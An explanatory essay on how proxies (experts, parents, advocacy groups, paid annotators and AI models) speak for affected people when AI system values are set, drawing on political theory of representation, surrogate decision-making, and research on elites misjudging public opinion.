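# When proxies speak for affected parties in setting the values of AI systems

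## Who is consulted when an AI system's values are set?

Developers and lawmakers decide how an AI system should behave, including which requests it refuses, what tone it takes with a frightened user, and whose writing it learns from. They rarely ask everyone affected, and instead consult proxies. Publishers answer for authors, parents for children, paid raters for the general public, and, more recently, AI models for citizens. Whether these proxies give the answers that the people themselves would have given is partly a question of political theory and partly one of measurement.

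In December 2025, OpenAI settled part of the question of whether ChatGPT may give emotional support to a 15-year-old by adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the chatbot's written rules. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company showed a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, and its wider work on teenagers drew on a network of physicians and a council of researchers. The council only advises. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The rules had become stricter by August 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) stated that the chatbot should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Fortune (2026) cites Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child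 development, as saying that staff developed the rules by going through the "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed a bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate. In California, legislators worked with families and children's advocates. In a California State Senate press release, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, welcomed the law named after him.

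Psychologists, physicians, company staff, legislators, advocates and bereaved parents have all had a say. The decision affects a different set of people, starting with 15-year-olds, who will not agree among themselves: one wants somewhere to rehearse a difficult conversation, another has nobody else to talk to at night, and a third is in danger and would hide it. Their parents may receive an alert, and their friends may hear less from them, or more. The decision also affects some adult users, because OpenAI estimates users' ages and gives the under-18 version to anyone whose age it is unsure of, until they verify it.

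OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists teenagers first among the groups the company says it works with, ahead of parents and educators, but does not explain how OpenAI asks for teenagers' views or what happens when they dislike a rule.

### Affected parties and proxies

*Value specification* means deciding what an AI system should do and refuse to do, through training data, ratings, written rules, product settings or law. An *affected party* is a person or group whose life or work changes because of the system's behaviour or training, whether or not they use the system. A *proxy* is a person, organisation or AI model whose answer a decision-maker uses in place of an affected party's own. *Divergence* is the difference between the proxy's answer to a question and the answer the affected parties would give.

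Calling someone a proxy is not a criticism. A four-year-old has no view on data retention, so someone else should form one on her behalf. But not every adviser is a proxy. A physician who tells a developer which warning signs tend to precede self-harm is supplying facts, but becomes a proxy when answering whether a teenager would want her mother to know. Both can happen in one meeting, and it is easy to trust the second answer because of the physician's expertise on the first.

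In statistics and machine learning, "proxy" also means a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure. A company that wants to know whether people benefit from its chatbot may count clicks or minutes instead. Minutes are a poor guide if lonely users stay longest, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's published rules include a commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site". A click count is not a representative, because no one can ask it for reasons and the users did not choose it and cannot dismiss it. The same is true of usage figures. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* reports that nearly three-quarters of teens have used AI companions and over half use them regularly, but a legislator cannot learn from either number what those teenagers would say about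 a ban.

Affected parties also differ in how directly they are connected to a system. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) adopts a distinction from organisational science between primary and secondary stakeholders. *Primary stakeholders* are the people a system clearly and directly affects, such as its users, or the parents and social workers who deal with a child-welfare algorithm. *Secondary stakeholders* influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They include volunteers whose moderation makes an online forum better training material, and programmers whose public code ends up in a dataset.

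Ajmani and her co-authors interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. One volunteer moderator knew that developers trained language models on data from her platform, and thought she could either leave a community she cared about or let them have the data. A commercial content moderator had a contract with her employer but had not realised that her work was training an AI system. An annotator on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, stopped when a job involved tagging photographs of border crossings and she began to wonder what the tags were for. The researchers recruited through advocacy mailing lists, moderator forums and researchers' chat groups, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of grievance exist than of how common they are. The interviews also show that annotators who speak for the public are themselves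 affected parties and usually have nobody to speak for them, which is easy to miss when people talk about "the user".

### Where proxies enter

The first chance to consult affected parties comes before a model exists, when a developer seeks permission to use training material. Often the power to grant it lies with a rights holder, such as a publisher, that decides for the authors whose work it controls. A platform may do the same for its users by licensing what they have posted.

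Next come the ratings. Developers have commonly shaped chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. It goes like this:

1. The developer gives a language model a prompt, and the model produces two or more answers.
2. *Annotators*, whom the developer pays to rate or compare outputs, read the answers and mark the one they prefer.
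3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, on a large number of these choices. It learns to score answers so that the wider the gap between two scores, the likelier it is that an annotator would pick the higher one.
4. The developer adjusts the first model, over many rounds, so that its answers earn higher scores.

Annotators are there to supply judgments that the developer can treat as the public's. Their part ends once their preferences have been used to train a reward model, which then stands in for them and scores far more answers than they ever read. If they tended to prefer the warmer of two replies to a distressed teenager, the chatbot becomes warmer, even if nobody wrote a rule about warmth.

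A *model specification* is a developer's written statement of how its AI should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The rules cover matters ranging from catastrophe to manners. In one example from the Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would break the rules by first making the user justify the venture ethically. OpenAI argues that such choices would still be necessary with a more intelligent model, because intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

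OpenAI's staff make most of these choices. Anyone at the company may comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. The public can also send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec begins with three goals: to make models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). An employee drafting a rule about distressed teenagers therefore has to consider both the teenagers' interests and the company's.

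How much a proxy's mistake matters depends on the type of rule. The Model Spec has defaults, which a user or developer can override, and hard rules, which they cannot. A user who finds the default tone too chatty can ask for a different one. OpenAI describes its under-18 safeguards alongside the hard rules, so a 15-year-old who thinks the company has misjudged her cannot change them within the conversation.

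Parents speak for their children through product settings when they link accounts. OpenAI lets them set quiet hours and choose times when a study mode is on by default, and it notifies them in some high-risk situations. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky say from experience with social media that parental controls "don't help most families" because people do not understand or adopt them. When parents don't use the controls, the platform's defaults apply, and the platform becomes the proxy for both parent and child.

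State laws also set rules for chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill on 28 October 2026. From 1 January, it bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). California's law, which OpenAI supported, sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

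Both sides of the New York debate claimed to be protecting teenagers. Common Sense Media wanted the features banned. A technology trade association, CCIA (2026), objected that the ban would eliminate adaptive tutoring and special-education tools that use emotional engagement, and might push minors towards unregulated foreign services. It proposed that the law cover only children under 13, to preserve teens' access to information. The association's members would also gain from a narrower law. That is a reason to check its argument, but not to assume that 15-year-olds would reject it. Someone at each company will also have to interpret the law, for example by deciding what counts as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

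AI models are the newest proxies. At any stage, a developer or a government can use a model to predict citizens' answers instead of asking them.

### What designers did before chatbots spread

Designers consulted substitutes for affected people before ChatGPT, and even those who set out to avoid the practice sometimes do it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) covers 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods, which are meant to give the people a system affects a part in designing it. It also draws on interviews with twelve of those authors.

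Participation was mostly limited. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but they had some say over the model itself, such as its features or objective, in only eight. They could not decide against using AI in any of the projects. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods, 57 did so only once.

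Often the affected people were missing altogether, and Delgado and colleagues found three substitutes for them:

- **Stand-ins familiar with the group.** Educators played the part of children in a project on how robots should interact with them, and trained actors played patients for a health-counselling bot. One interviewee turned to employees of his or her own company who shared a background with the intended users, while granting that people who work in technology may be "strange in different ways".
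- **Design researchers as mediators.** Specialists in user experience talked to the participants and carried the results to the engineers. One interviewee said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all."
- **Models of people's preferences.** Participants trained a model on their own choices, and the model then voted for them. In one project, on allocating resources, many participants had changed their priorities by the end of the exercise, so that the model was chasing "a moving target".

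These findings reflect AI development as it stood in 2023. Nine of the twelve interviewees had built systems that make predictions, and only one had worked on conversational AI. The corpus also leaves out developers who never claimed to be participatory, so actual practice was probably worse than the counts suggest. The three categories still apply better than the percentages do. OpenAI's outside experts resemble the stand-ins, its child-development staff do something close to the mediators' job, and a reward model is a model of preferences on a much larger scale.

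### Why they use proxies

The interviewees gave practical reasons, most of them good. The plainest was scale, since the researcher on the allocation project had a minute or so to make each decision and could not have people "constantly voting like 100 times a day". In every sector, deadlines, funding and management targets limited the time for talking to anyone. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," said one industry practitioner, who thought two hours better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues do not accept that some consultation is always better than none, because a token effort can reinforce the existing balance of power or crowd out more serious consultation.

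Several interviewees said that people without technical training cannot discuss a design choice until someone explains its consequences, and it is quicker to ask a specialist who already understands them. This is a good reason to include someone who can explain the consequences, but a weaker reason to let that person answer for the people affected. A teenager who has never heard of a reward model can still say whether she wants her parents told.

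Convenience or the law can limit who is consulted. One team began with the people it could easily contact and left out the groups it most hoped to benefit, which the researcher involved called "kind of bad". A researcher on a social-welfare project described the children in it as stakeholders without any agency, "because by law they're not capable of making decisions". Whatever the project's budget, an adult would have answered for them, and the project could at most influence which adult.

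## What entitles someone to speak for others?

A developer deciding which adult should speak for a child, or which organisation should speak for an author, needs some idea of what makes a good representative. Political theorists have proposed several criteria, mostly with elected politicians in mind. Few of the proxies that AI developers consult would meet all of them.

### Tests made for politicians

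Much of the modern debate begins with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In her simplest definition, to represent people is to make them "present again" where they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she distinguished four views of what this involves, and each suggests a different question to ask about a representative.

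The formalistic view is about procedure. *Authorisation* means people gave the representative the right to speak for them, and *accountability* means the representative must answer to them afterwards. Elections provide both, since voters choose the representative and can later remove them. Descriptive representation depends on resemblance, such as having lived a similar life. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them. Substantive representation depends on whether the representative acts in the interest of the people represented.

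A proxy can do well on one test and badly on another. Teenagers didn't elect the researchers on OpenAI's well-being council and can't dismiss them, but the researchers may know more than teenagers do about what keeps teenagers safe. A 15-year-old picked at random would resemble the affected group much more closely, but would have no more authority to speak for teenagers than the researchers do and might know nothing about self-harm.

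Pitkin distrusted resemblance as a test because it leaves no room for accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks resemblance is valuable in some circumstances, including when a group distrusts outsiders or has not yet worked out its interests. Many people probably have not yet worked out their views about AI. A teenager who has never considered whether a chatbot should alert her mother can at least react to the idea as a teenager, while a physician has to imagine a teenager's reaction. But someone who shares one trait with a group may differ from much of it in other ways. The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who inadvertently speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

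Pitkin's fuller definition of representing is "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, emphasised interest. Pitkin explains that he thought Bristol's members of Parliament could represent Birmingham, which then elected none, because both cities shared the trading interest. This works only if each place has a single interest that an outsider can recognise. A developer that let a film studio answer for screenwriters about training data would make the same assumption. Both belong to the film industry, but the studio might collect a licence fee while the writers lost work.

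### Instructions or judgment

Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative should not sacrifice "his unbiassed opinion, his mature judgment, his enlightened conscience" to them. Theorists call such a representative a *trustee*, as distinct from a *delegate*, who does what the represented have said they want.

Suppose most teenagers in a survey oppose alerts to parents. A delegate passes this on as the answer, while a trustee who believes alerts save lives recommends them anyway. Pitkin thought each side of this dispute was partly right. A representative has to act independently, or there would be no need for one, but the represented must in some sense be acting through the representative, so there should be no serious and persistent conflict between them. On this view, a trustee may overrule the survey on alerts, but one who overruled teenagers on everything would no longer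 be representing them.

Another political theorist, Andrew Rehfeld, argues that the contrast between delegates and trustees conflates three separate matters: whose good representatives aim at, whose judgment they rely on, and how much they respond to sanctions. A physician on a company panel may sincerely aim at the good of teenagers, rely on her own judgment, and face no possible sanction from teenagers.

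### When the represented cannot impose sanctions

The physician may still be accountable to somebody. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) distinguish accountability to the people who entrusted someone with power from accountability to the people its use affects. She could be fully accountable to the company that invited her without being at all accountable to its users.

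Mansbridge argues that representatives can be accountable without facing sanctions, by "giving an account" of what they did and why. She also argues that people do better to choose a representative who already wants what they want than to choose badly and then monitor them. This is a sensible defence of consulting, say, a dedicated children's doctor. But Mansbridge is describing a choice made by the people represented. A developer making the choice may pick representatives who agree with it.

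In *Accountability in an unequal world*, Jennifer Rubenstein proposes that when people are too weak to sanction those with power over them, a third party can act in their place. She calls this *surrogate accountability*. *Guarding the guards* describes a similar arrangement for international organisations, in which third parties set human rights standards, review the organisations' behaviour and impose sanctions. For a chatbot, a legislature might set the standard, independent researchers might test the product, and a court might impose a fine. Rubenstein regards surrogate accountability as a second-best that is usually inferior to the ordinary kind. One drawback is that a teenager using the chatbot gains protection but cannot make the court act, or tell it that it is punishing the wrong thing.

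Third parties can also do damage. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein, 2014) discusses a provision of the American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that required companies to show that their minerals either came from outside the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two advocacy groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, led the campaign for the provision and helped write it, and the miners it affected had no means of removing either group. Academics and activists in both countries warned that mining companies would leave rather than comply, putting tens of thousands of miners out of work without doing much to reduce the fighting. Rubenstein judges that this seems largely to have happened, although ENOUGH disagreed.

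Rubenstein would treat the campaigners as holders of something close to governmental power and ask whether they misused it. She thinks it is wrong to criticise them for representing the miners badly, because such organisations usually deny that they represent anyone. In one survey, fewer than 10% of those examined claimed to speak for the global South or its organisations. Her approach also suits AI advisers, because a panel that has shaped a rule for millions of users should not escape criticism by saying that it only gave advice.

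### How an audience makes a representative

The Stanford philosopher Wendy Salkin has a different answer to people who deny being representatives, which is that they do not get to decide. Her subject is the *informal political representative*, who speaks or acts for a group on a public matter although no regular procedure of election or selection put them there. Her account goes in steps:

1. An audience treats someone as speaking for a group. It might invite them to stand in for the group, rely on their word about what members want, treat them as a credible source about the group, or attribute their statements to its members.
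2. This treatment makes them the group's representative for that audience, in that context. It doesn't matter whether they volunteered, or whether the group agrees.
3. They now have power to influence what the audience believes about the group.
4. Because of that power, they may owe duties to the group. The audience has duties as well, because it conferred the power.

Salkin's main example is Martin Luther King's part in the Montgomery bus boycott. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021) recounts how the city's mayor asked a Black delegation in December 1955, "Who is the spokesman?" Everyone looked at King, and the mayor told him to come forward. King accepted the role. Other representatives are *conscripts*, who don't want the role or don't know they have it. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom reviewers have treated as the voice of Black America, objected, "I didn't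 ask for a crown."

Salkin also imagines Ambor, a Jamaican student at an American university, whose white classmates foolishly ask her what it is like to grow up Black in the United States, though they know she didn't grow up there. Salkin argues that Ambor is a representative despite their mistake, because the classmates will still form beliefs about Black Americans from whatever she tells them, and a theory should acknowledge this power even when the audience confers it by mistake. This claim is easier to accept once one sees that being a representative in this sense entitles Ambor to nothing.

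Whether someone is entitled to speak for others depends on what they do once they take on the role. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin, 2021) sets out two kinds of duty for representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups. "Democracy within" requires them to consult the group's members, keep them informed, welcome their criticism, and train possible replacements so that the group doesn't come to depend on one person. "Justice without" requires them to use their position against the group's oppression.

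Consulting a group can conflict with getting it a good deal. Salkin imagines King in private negotiations, with a good offer that would lapse if he took it back to the bus riders. She thinks he should normally consult them anyway, since otherwise he would be managing their lives for them. She allows exceptions, for instance when the group has already authorised him or when delay would expose people to violence.

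A conscript owes less, so Ambor may refuse to answer if the request is demeaning or the burden too great, unless the group urgently needs her in particular. Salkin puts more of the responsibility on audiences. In her 2024 book, *Speaking for Others*, she argues that an audience may treat someone as a group's representative only after concluding that the person plausibly knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation, and that there is no standing reason against treating them this way. One such reason is that dominant groups commonly assume any member of a minority can speak for all of it.

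### Inviting an association to speak for "creators"

Suppose a developer is deciding how its image generator should handle requests to imitate living artists. It invites an association of professional illustrators with 4,000 members to a meeting, and the developer's notes begin, "Creators told us...". By Salkin's account, the developer's invitation and notes have made the association a representative of creators in the developer's eyes, even if its president spent the meeting talking about her members. The four conditions give different results for the association's members and for creators in general.

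| Condition | Speaking for its members | Speaking for "creators" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows enough | Probably, about fees and commissions | Doubtful for musicians, or for hobbyists who post drawings for free |
| Is willing | Yes, on subjects its officers have taken up | Unknown until the developer asks |
| Has or would have authorisation | In part: members elected the officers, perhaps before image generators existed | Most creators never had a vote |
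| No standing reason against | Depends on how divided the members are | The developer would be assuming that creators think alike |

In a close parallel that Salkin discusses, Ambor has been elected president of her university's Black Student Association. Her election is evidence that most voting members want her to lead the association, but it is weaker evidence of what Black students who never joined want. The illustrators' association is in a worse position, because people don't agree on who counts as a "creator". Michael Saward, a political theorist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that representatives partly construct the groups they claim to speak for. "Creators" may be such a group, existing mainly because a developer wanted one body to talk to.

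How much authority the association needs also depends on what it does at the meeting. It needs little to report that its members dislike imitation of their styles. But Salkin holds that only a representative whom the group has authorised can make concessions on its behalf. On this view, if the president accepts imitation in return for a fee, she has not accepted it for an illustrator outside the association who would refuse at any price. She may still weaken that illustrator's position. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois made this complaint about Booker T. Washington, whose moderate demands for Black Southerners let white Americans reply, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it."

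The developer could also invite this association because it expects an easy agreement. During the boycott, Montgomery's mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside King's organisation and announced a settlement that reserved the front seats for white passengers. In her 2021 article, Salkin held that the mayor had not himself made the ministers representatives, because he did not sincerely believe they were and was trying to get the public to believe it. Her book defines the role by how an audience treats someone. That definition seems to deserve more weight here, because an illustrator has to live with the policy whatever doubts the developer privately has about the association.

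The developer can still hold the meeting, but it should record the answer as that of 4,000 professional illustrators, ask how the association arrived at it and how many members disagreed, and seek other artists' views separately. The association should correct the notes if they attribute the answer to artists more broadly, and tell its members what it said, preferably before the developer acts on it.

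### What people would choose, and what is good for them

Even an authorised representative needs a standard for making decisions. The *substituted judgment* standard requires a proxy to choose what the represented person would have chosen, while the *best-interests* standard requires the proxy to choose what is best for that person. Both are used in medicine, where relatives often decide for patients who cannot.

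Substituted judgment and best interests usually lead to the same decision, but they can conflict, as when a Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily. For twenty years she has told her family that she would refuse a blood transfusion even if she would die without one. A transfusion would very probably save her, and nothing else will. Her brother, who does not share her faith, has to decide for her. He would refuse the transfusion under substituted judgment but consent to it under best interests, understood as her survival and health.

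Relias Media's *Challenges with Surrogate Informed Consent* describes the central ethical question as whether a surrogate's decision fits the patient's "preferences, interests, and values". This does not help the brother, because her preferences and her medical interests require opposite decisions. He could count living by her faith among her interests, so that both standards would require him to refuse, but he would have reached that answer by consulting her wishes. Political theorists have the same difficulty with "interest", which can mean what people want or what is good for them, whether or not they want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have no agreed way to measure what is good for people, and many political scientists study stated preferences instead.

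Substituted judgment means deciding as the person would have decided. A brother who does this for his sister has no instructions from her, as a delegate would, so he has to infer her answer from what he knows of her, and relatives can guess wrong. The standard also can't be applied when someone has never held relevant views. A four-year-old has no views on data retention, for example, so her parents have to consider what is good for her.

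If a proxy is supposed to predict the answer that affected people would give, any difference between the two answers is an error, but a proxy who is supposed to protect them may differ deliberately and should be able to defend doing so. When a physician tells a developer that a chatbot should alert a girl's mother, the developer should ask whether the physician means that the girl would want this or that it would be good for her whether she wants it or not. For most matters of tone and content, a 15-year-old's own view is a reasonable guide. When her life is in danger, there is a much stronger case for acting in her best interests even if she disagrees, and for telling her in advance that the chatbot works this way.

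### The case for using proxies

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, points out that the principle also denies a say to people who are not significantly affected, unless they legitimately represent those who are. A proxy therefore needs a justification for having a say, and there are several good ones.

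Very young children and some people with severe disabilities cannot tell a developer what they think of a rule, and if nobody speaks for them, the developer will hear only from those who can. Salkin recommends consulting people in close contact with them. Even a very young child can show that a talking toy frightens her, so this inability justifies a proxy only on the questions that the person cannot answer, and only for as long as that remains true.

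Others can speak but have no influence until they do so together. A union is harder to ignore than one worker who complains about a contract. Large groups also need someone to act before everyone has had a say. About 40,000 Black residents rode Montgomery's buses, but the organisers of the boycott began by consulting a few dozen community leaders, only about twenty of whom stayed to the end of the meeting. According to Salkin, the organisers had authority because almost nobody took the bus on Monday. Any rider who disagreed could have boarded one. A collective may reasonably bargain for people who can refuse in some similar way. People whose work is already in a training set often can't, like the volunteer moderator whose only options were to leave her community or let developers have its data.

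Speaking can also be dangerous or exhausting. In an interview with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Salkin mentions undocumented Americans, who risk deportation if they identify themselves, and scholars in repressive states, who risk prison. An outsider can voice their concerns safely. Her book adds cases where an audience would not believe members of the group, or where a forum excludes them. These are reasons to let an outsider carry a message, but not to let the outsider decide what it should be. Where the danger comes from publicity, an anonymous channel might work better. Salkin thinks representatives of hidden groups have a stronger duty to provide safe ways to complain because they cannot easily consult people beforehand.

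It is hard to pass on a message without shaping it. Rubenstein observes that organisations which describe themselves as microphones for others still choose whose voices to amplify. In what she calls the involvement/influence dilemma, powerful outsiders find it difficult to help with a problem without having undue influence over it. Staying out also has drawbacks, particularly if the outsiders helped to cause the problem. A charity that speaks to an AI developer on behalf of undocumented workers should at least disclose how it chose the workers it listened to.

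Finally, some people would rather have someone else speak for them. Few users want to spend an evening on a draft rule about flattery, and an adult who asks a consumer group to read it for her is exercising her own judgment. She has delegated that question to that group, and she can change her mind. This argument does not extend to people who merely said nothing. Salkin warns that silence in an oppressed group may be an effect of the oppression, and even comfortable users may be silent only because nobody told them about the draft.

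## Why does a proxy's answer differ from that of the people represented?

An illustrators' association can advise a developer in good faith and still recommend something that most artists would reject. The association may want a different outcome than those artists do, it may misunderstand the members it talks to, or it may understand them correctly when their views differ from those of artists who never get in touch. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and simple arithmetic can distinguish them.

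### Splitting the divergence into parts

Suppose the developer asks how strictly an image generator should treat requests to imitate living artists, on a scale from 0 (it always complies) to 100 (it always refuses). Four numbers matter:

- *t* is the average preference of all the affected artists.
- *s* is the average preference of the artists the association hears from.
- *b* is what the association believes *s* to be.
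- *r* is what the association recommends.

The divergence is *r* − *t*. Adding and subtracting *b* and *s* leaves it unchanged, so

*r* − *t* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *s*) + (*s* − *t*)

The three brackets are the *interest*, *information* and *coverage* terms. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *t* = 70, *s* = 60, *b* = 55 and *r* = 35.

| Term | Calculation | Points | What might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
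| Interest | 35 − 55 | −20 | The association expects income from licensing imitation |
| Information | 55 − 60 | −5 | Its staff misread their members' replies |
| Coverage | 60 − 70 | −10 | Established illustrators reply most, and they worry less |
| Divergence | 35 − 70 | −35 | |

A perfect survey of the members who already reply would remove only 5 of the 35 points, and possibly none. The association would then believe 60 and, if it still shaded its advice by 20, would recommend 40. But if it had settled on 35 whatever its members said, the interest term would grow from 20 points to 25 as the information term vanished, and the gap would stay the same. The identity only divides the gap into parts, so it can't be used to predict how a proxy will react to being corrected. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* reports that Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate their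 constituents' financial struggles, and that correcting them did not change their opinions.

"Interest" here covers any deliberate departure, including a selfless one. If a physician recommends alerts to parents while believing that teenagers would oppose them, her answer has a large interest term, but this is a fault only if the developer asked her for substituted judgment. The term can also reduce the divergence. If the association knew that its contacts were unusually relaxed, it might recommend 65 despite believing that they wanted 55, and its answer would be 5 points from the true figure.

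Errors can also cancel. A proxy with a coverage error of +10 and an interest term of −10 gives the right answer, and removing its conflict of interest would make the answer worse. A small total divergence on one question is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will do well on the next.

Averages also hide disagreement. If half the artists want 20 and half want 80, a proxy who says 50 has no average error, but every artist is 30 points from the recommendation. If the proxy says 20, the average distance is still 30, but half the artists get exactly what they want and the other half are 60 points away. Choosing between these answers depends on how much worse one 60-point gap is than two 30-point gaps, which *r* − *t* does not measure.

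### What proxies believe, and whom they hear from

The coverage term depends on how many people the proxy misses and how different they are. If the proxy hears from a share *h* of the affected people, and the rest have an average preference of *u*, then

*s* − *t* = (1 − *h*)(*s* − *u*)

Hearing from only a few people causes little error in the average when those few are typical. Suppose the association hears from one artist in five, and those artists average 60. The others must average 72.5 for the overall average to be 70, so the coverage term is 0.8 × (60 − 72.5) = −10. If the others had also averaged 60, leaving them out would have caused no error.

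A proxy's answer can differ from that of the people represented because the proxy is mistaken about what they think. Such mistakes are common at least in politics, where researchers can compare what representatives believe about voters with surveys and referendum results. Dexter, a scholar of Congress quoted in *The View from the Hill*, wrote in 1957 that "the congressman represents his image of the district". Miller and Stokes (1963) investigated this in *Constituency Influence in Congress*. According to Cnudde and McCrone's summary of the result, the district influenced a congressman's votes mainly through his perception of local attitudes. If that perception was wrong, the error would affect his votes too.

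Such errors can be large. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, though Republicans accounted for much of the error. The error exceeded 20 percentage points on gun control. These surveys measure the difference between a politician's belief and opinion in the whole district (*b* − *t*), which combines the information and coverage errors.

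Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, tried to separate two causes of politicians' errors about what voters think. One is unequal exposure, since politicians hear more from affluent and organised voters. The other is *social projection*, or assuming that other people share one's own views. Pereira compared two decades of surveys of Swedish members of parliament with surveys of voters on 24 issues. A member's chance of correctly identifying the majority view fell by 12 points when white-collar voters disagreed with the party's median voter. Members also overestimated support for policies they favoured themselves. Unequal exposure produces a coverage error, while projection produces an information error that would remain even if a politician heard from everyone equally.

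Aides and organisations can also give answers that differ from those of the people they represent. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) found that senior congressional staff systematically misjudged constituents' opinions, and that staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. The survey covered 91 offices and five policy proposals, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*. Pereira cites work by Strolovitch showing that organisations for low-income people or racial minorities are much less active on issues that affect their disadvantaged members. A developer who consults such an organisation may hear mainly about the concerns of its better-off members.

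Part of this difference is easy to fix. Pereira asked 2,917 local officials in Switzerland to predict how their municipalities would vote in two referendums. Encouraging them to think about the electorate more broadly raised their chance of predicting the majority correctly by 4 to 9 percentage points. A warning against projection made officials less prone to overestimate support for their own side, but no better at predicting the majority. Pereira scored answers by whether they picked the right side, so the experiment doesn't show by how many points the encouragement reduced *b* − *t*. It also didn't test what officials would do with a more accurate belief.

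The proxies in AI development mostly resemble lobbyists and officials more than legislators. According to the Niskanen Center, Alexander Furnas found that unelected government officials, lobbyists and media figures also assumed that public opinion was closer to their own than it was.

### Advice from an interested party

A proxy with a stake in the answer can also affect what the developer believes, because the developer often has no other source of information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much decision-makers can learn from an adviser whose goals differ slightly from their own.

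A hypothetical charity runs a helpline for teenagers and knows exactly how strict they want a rule on parental alerts to be, expressed as a number *x* between 0 and 1. The developer wants to set the rule at *x* but knows only that every value is equally likely. The charity is more cautious than the teenagers and wants *x* + 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen rule and the one it wants. The charity can say anything without penalty, the developer cannot check it, and both know about the 0.1 difference.

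An exact report will not work. If the developer believed whatever number it heard, a charity that knew *x* was 0.5 would say 0.6. A vaguer report can work, however. A lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the derivation for a general bias, and with a bias of 0.1 it goes like this:

1. The charity says only whether *x* is below or above some cut-off, *c*.
2. The developer picks the middle of the range it has heard, which is *c*/2 after "below" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "above".
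3. When *x* is exactly *c*, the charity must like both rules equally. Otherwise it would misreport values close to the cut-off.
4. The charity then wants *c* + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two rules. The halfway point is *c*/2 + 1/4, which gives *c* = 0.3.

The developer therefore sets the rule at 0.15 after "below 0.3" and at 0.65 after "above 0.3". This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. A cut-off at 0.5 would not be an equilibrium. The developer would set the rule at 0.25 or 0.75, and a charity that knew *x* was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75. The charity would say "above" even though *x* was below 0.5, and the developer would stop believing it.

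When the bias is 0.1, no equilibrium has a third message. To keep the charity honest, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. A bias of 0.05 leaves room for three messages, and a bias of 0.01 leaves room for seven. With two messages, the cut-off between them is 1/2 minus twice the bias, which reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the charity can convey nothing.

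A developer who knows the bias can't correct for it by subtracting it, because if the developer took 0.1 off every report, the charity would add 0.2. Any code that let the developer work out *x* exactly would fail in the same way, because the charity would send the message meant for *x* + 0.1. Knowing the bias does protect the developer from being misled on average, since the rule averages 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as the average of *x*. But a developer who hears "above 0.3" still can't tell 0.35 from 0.95.

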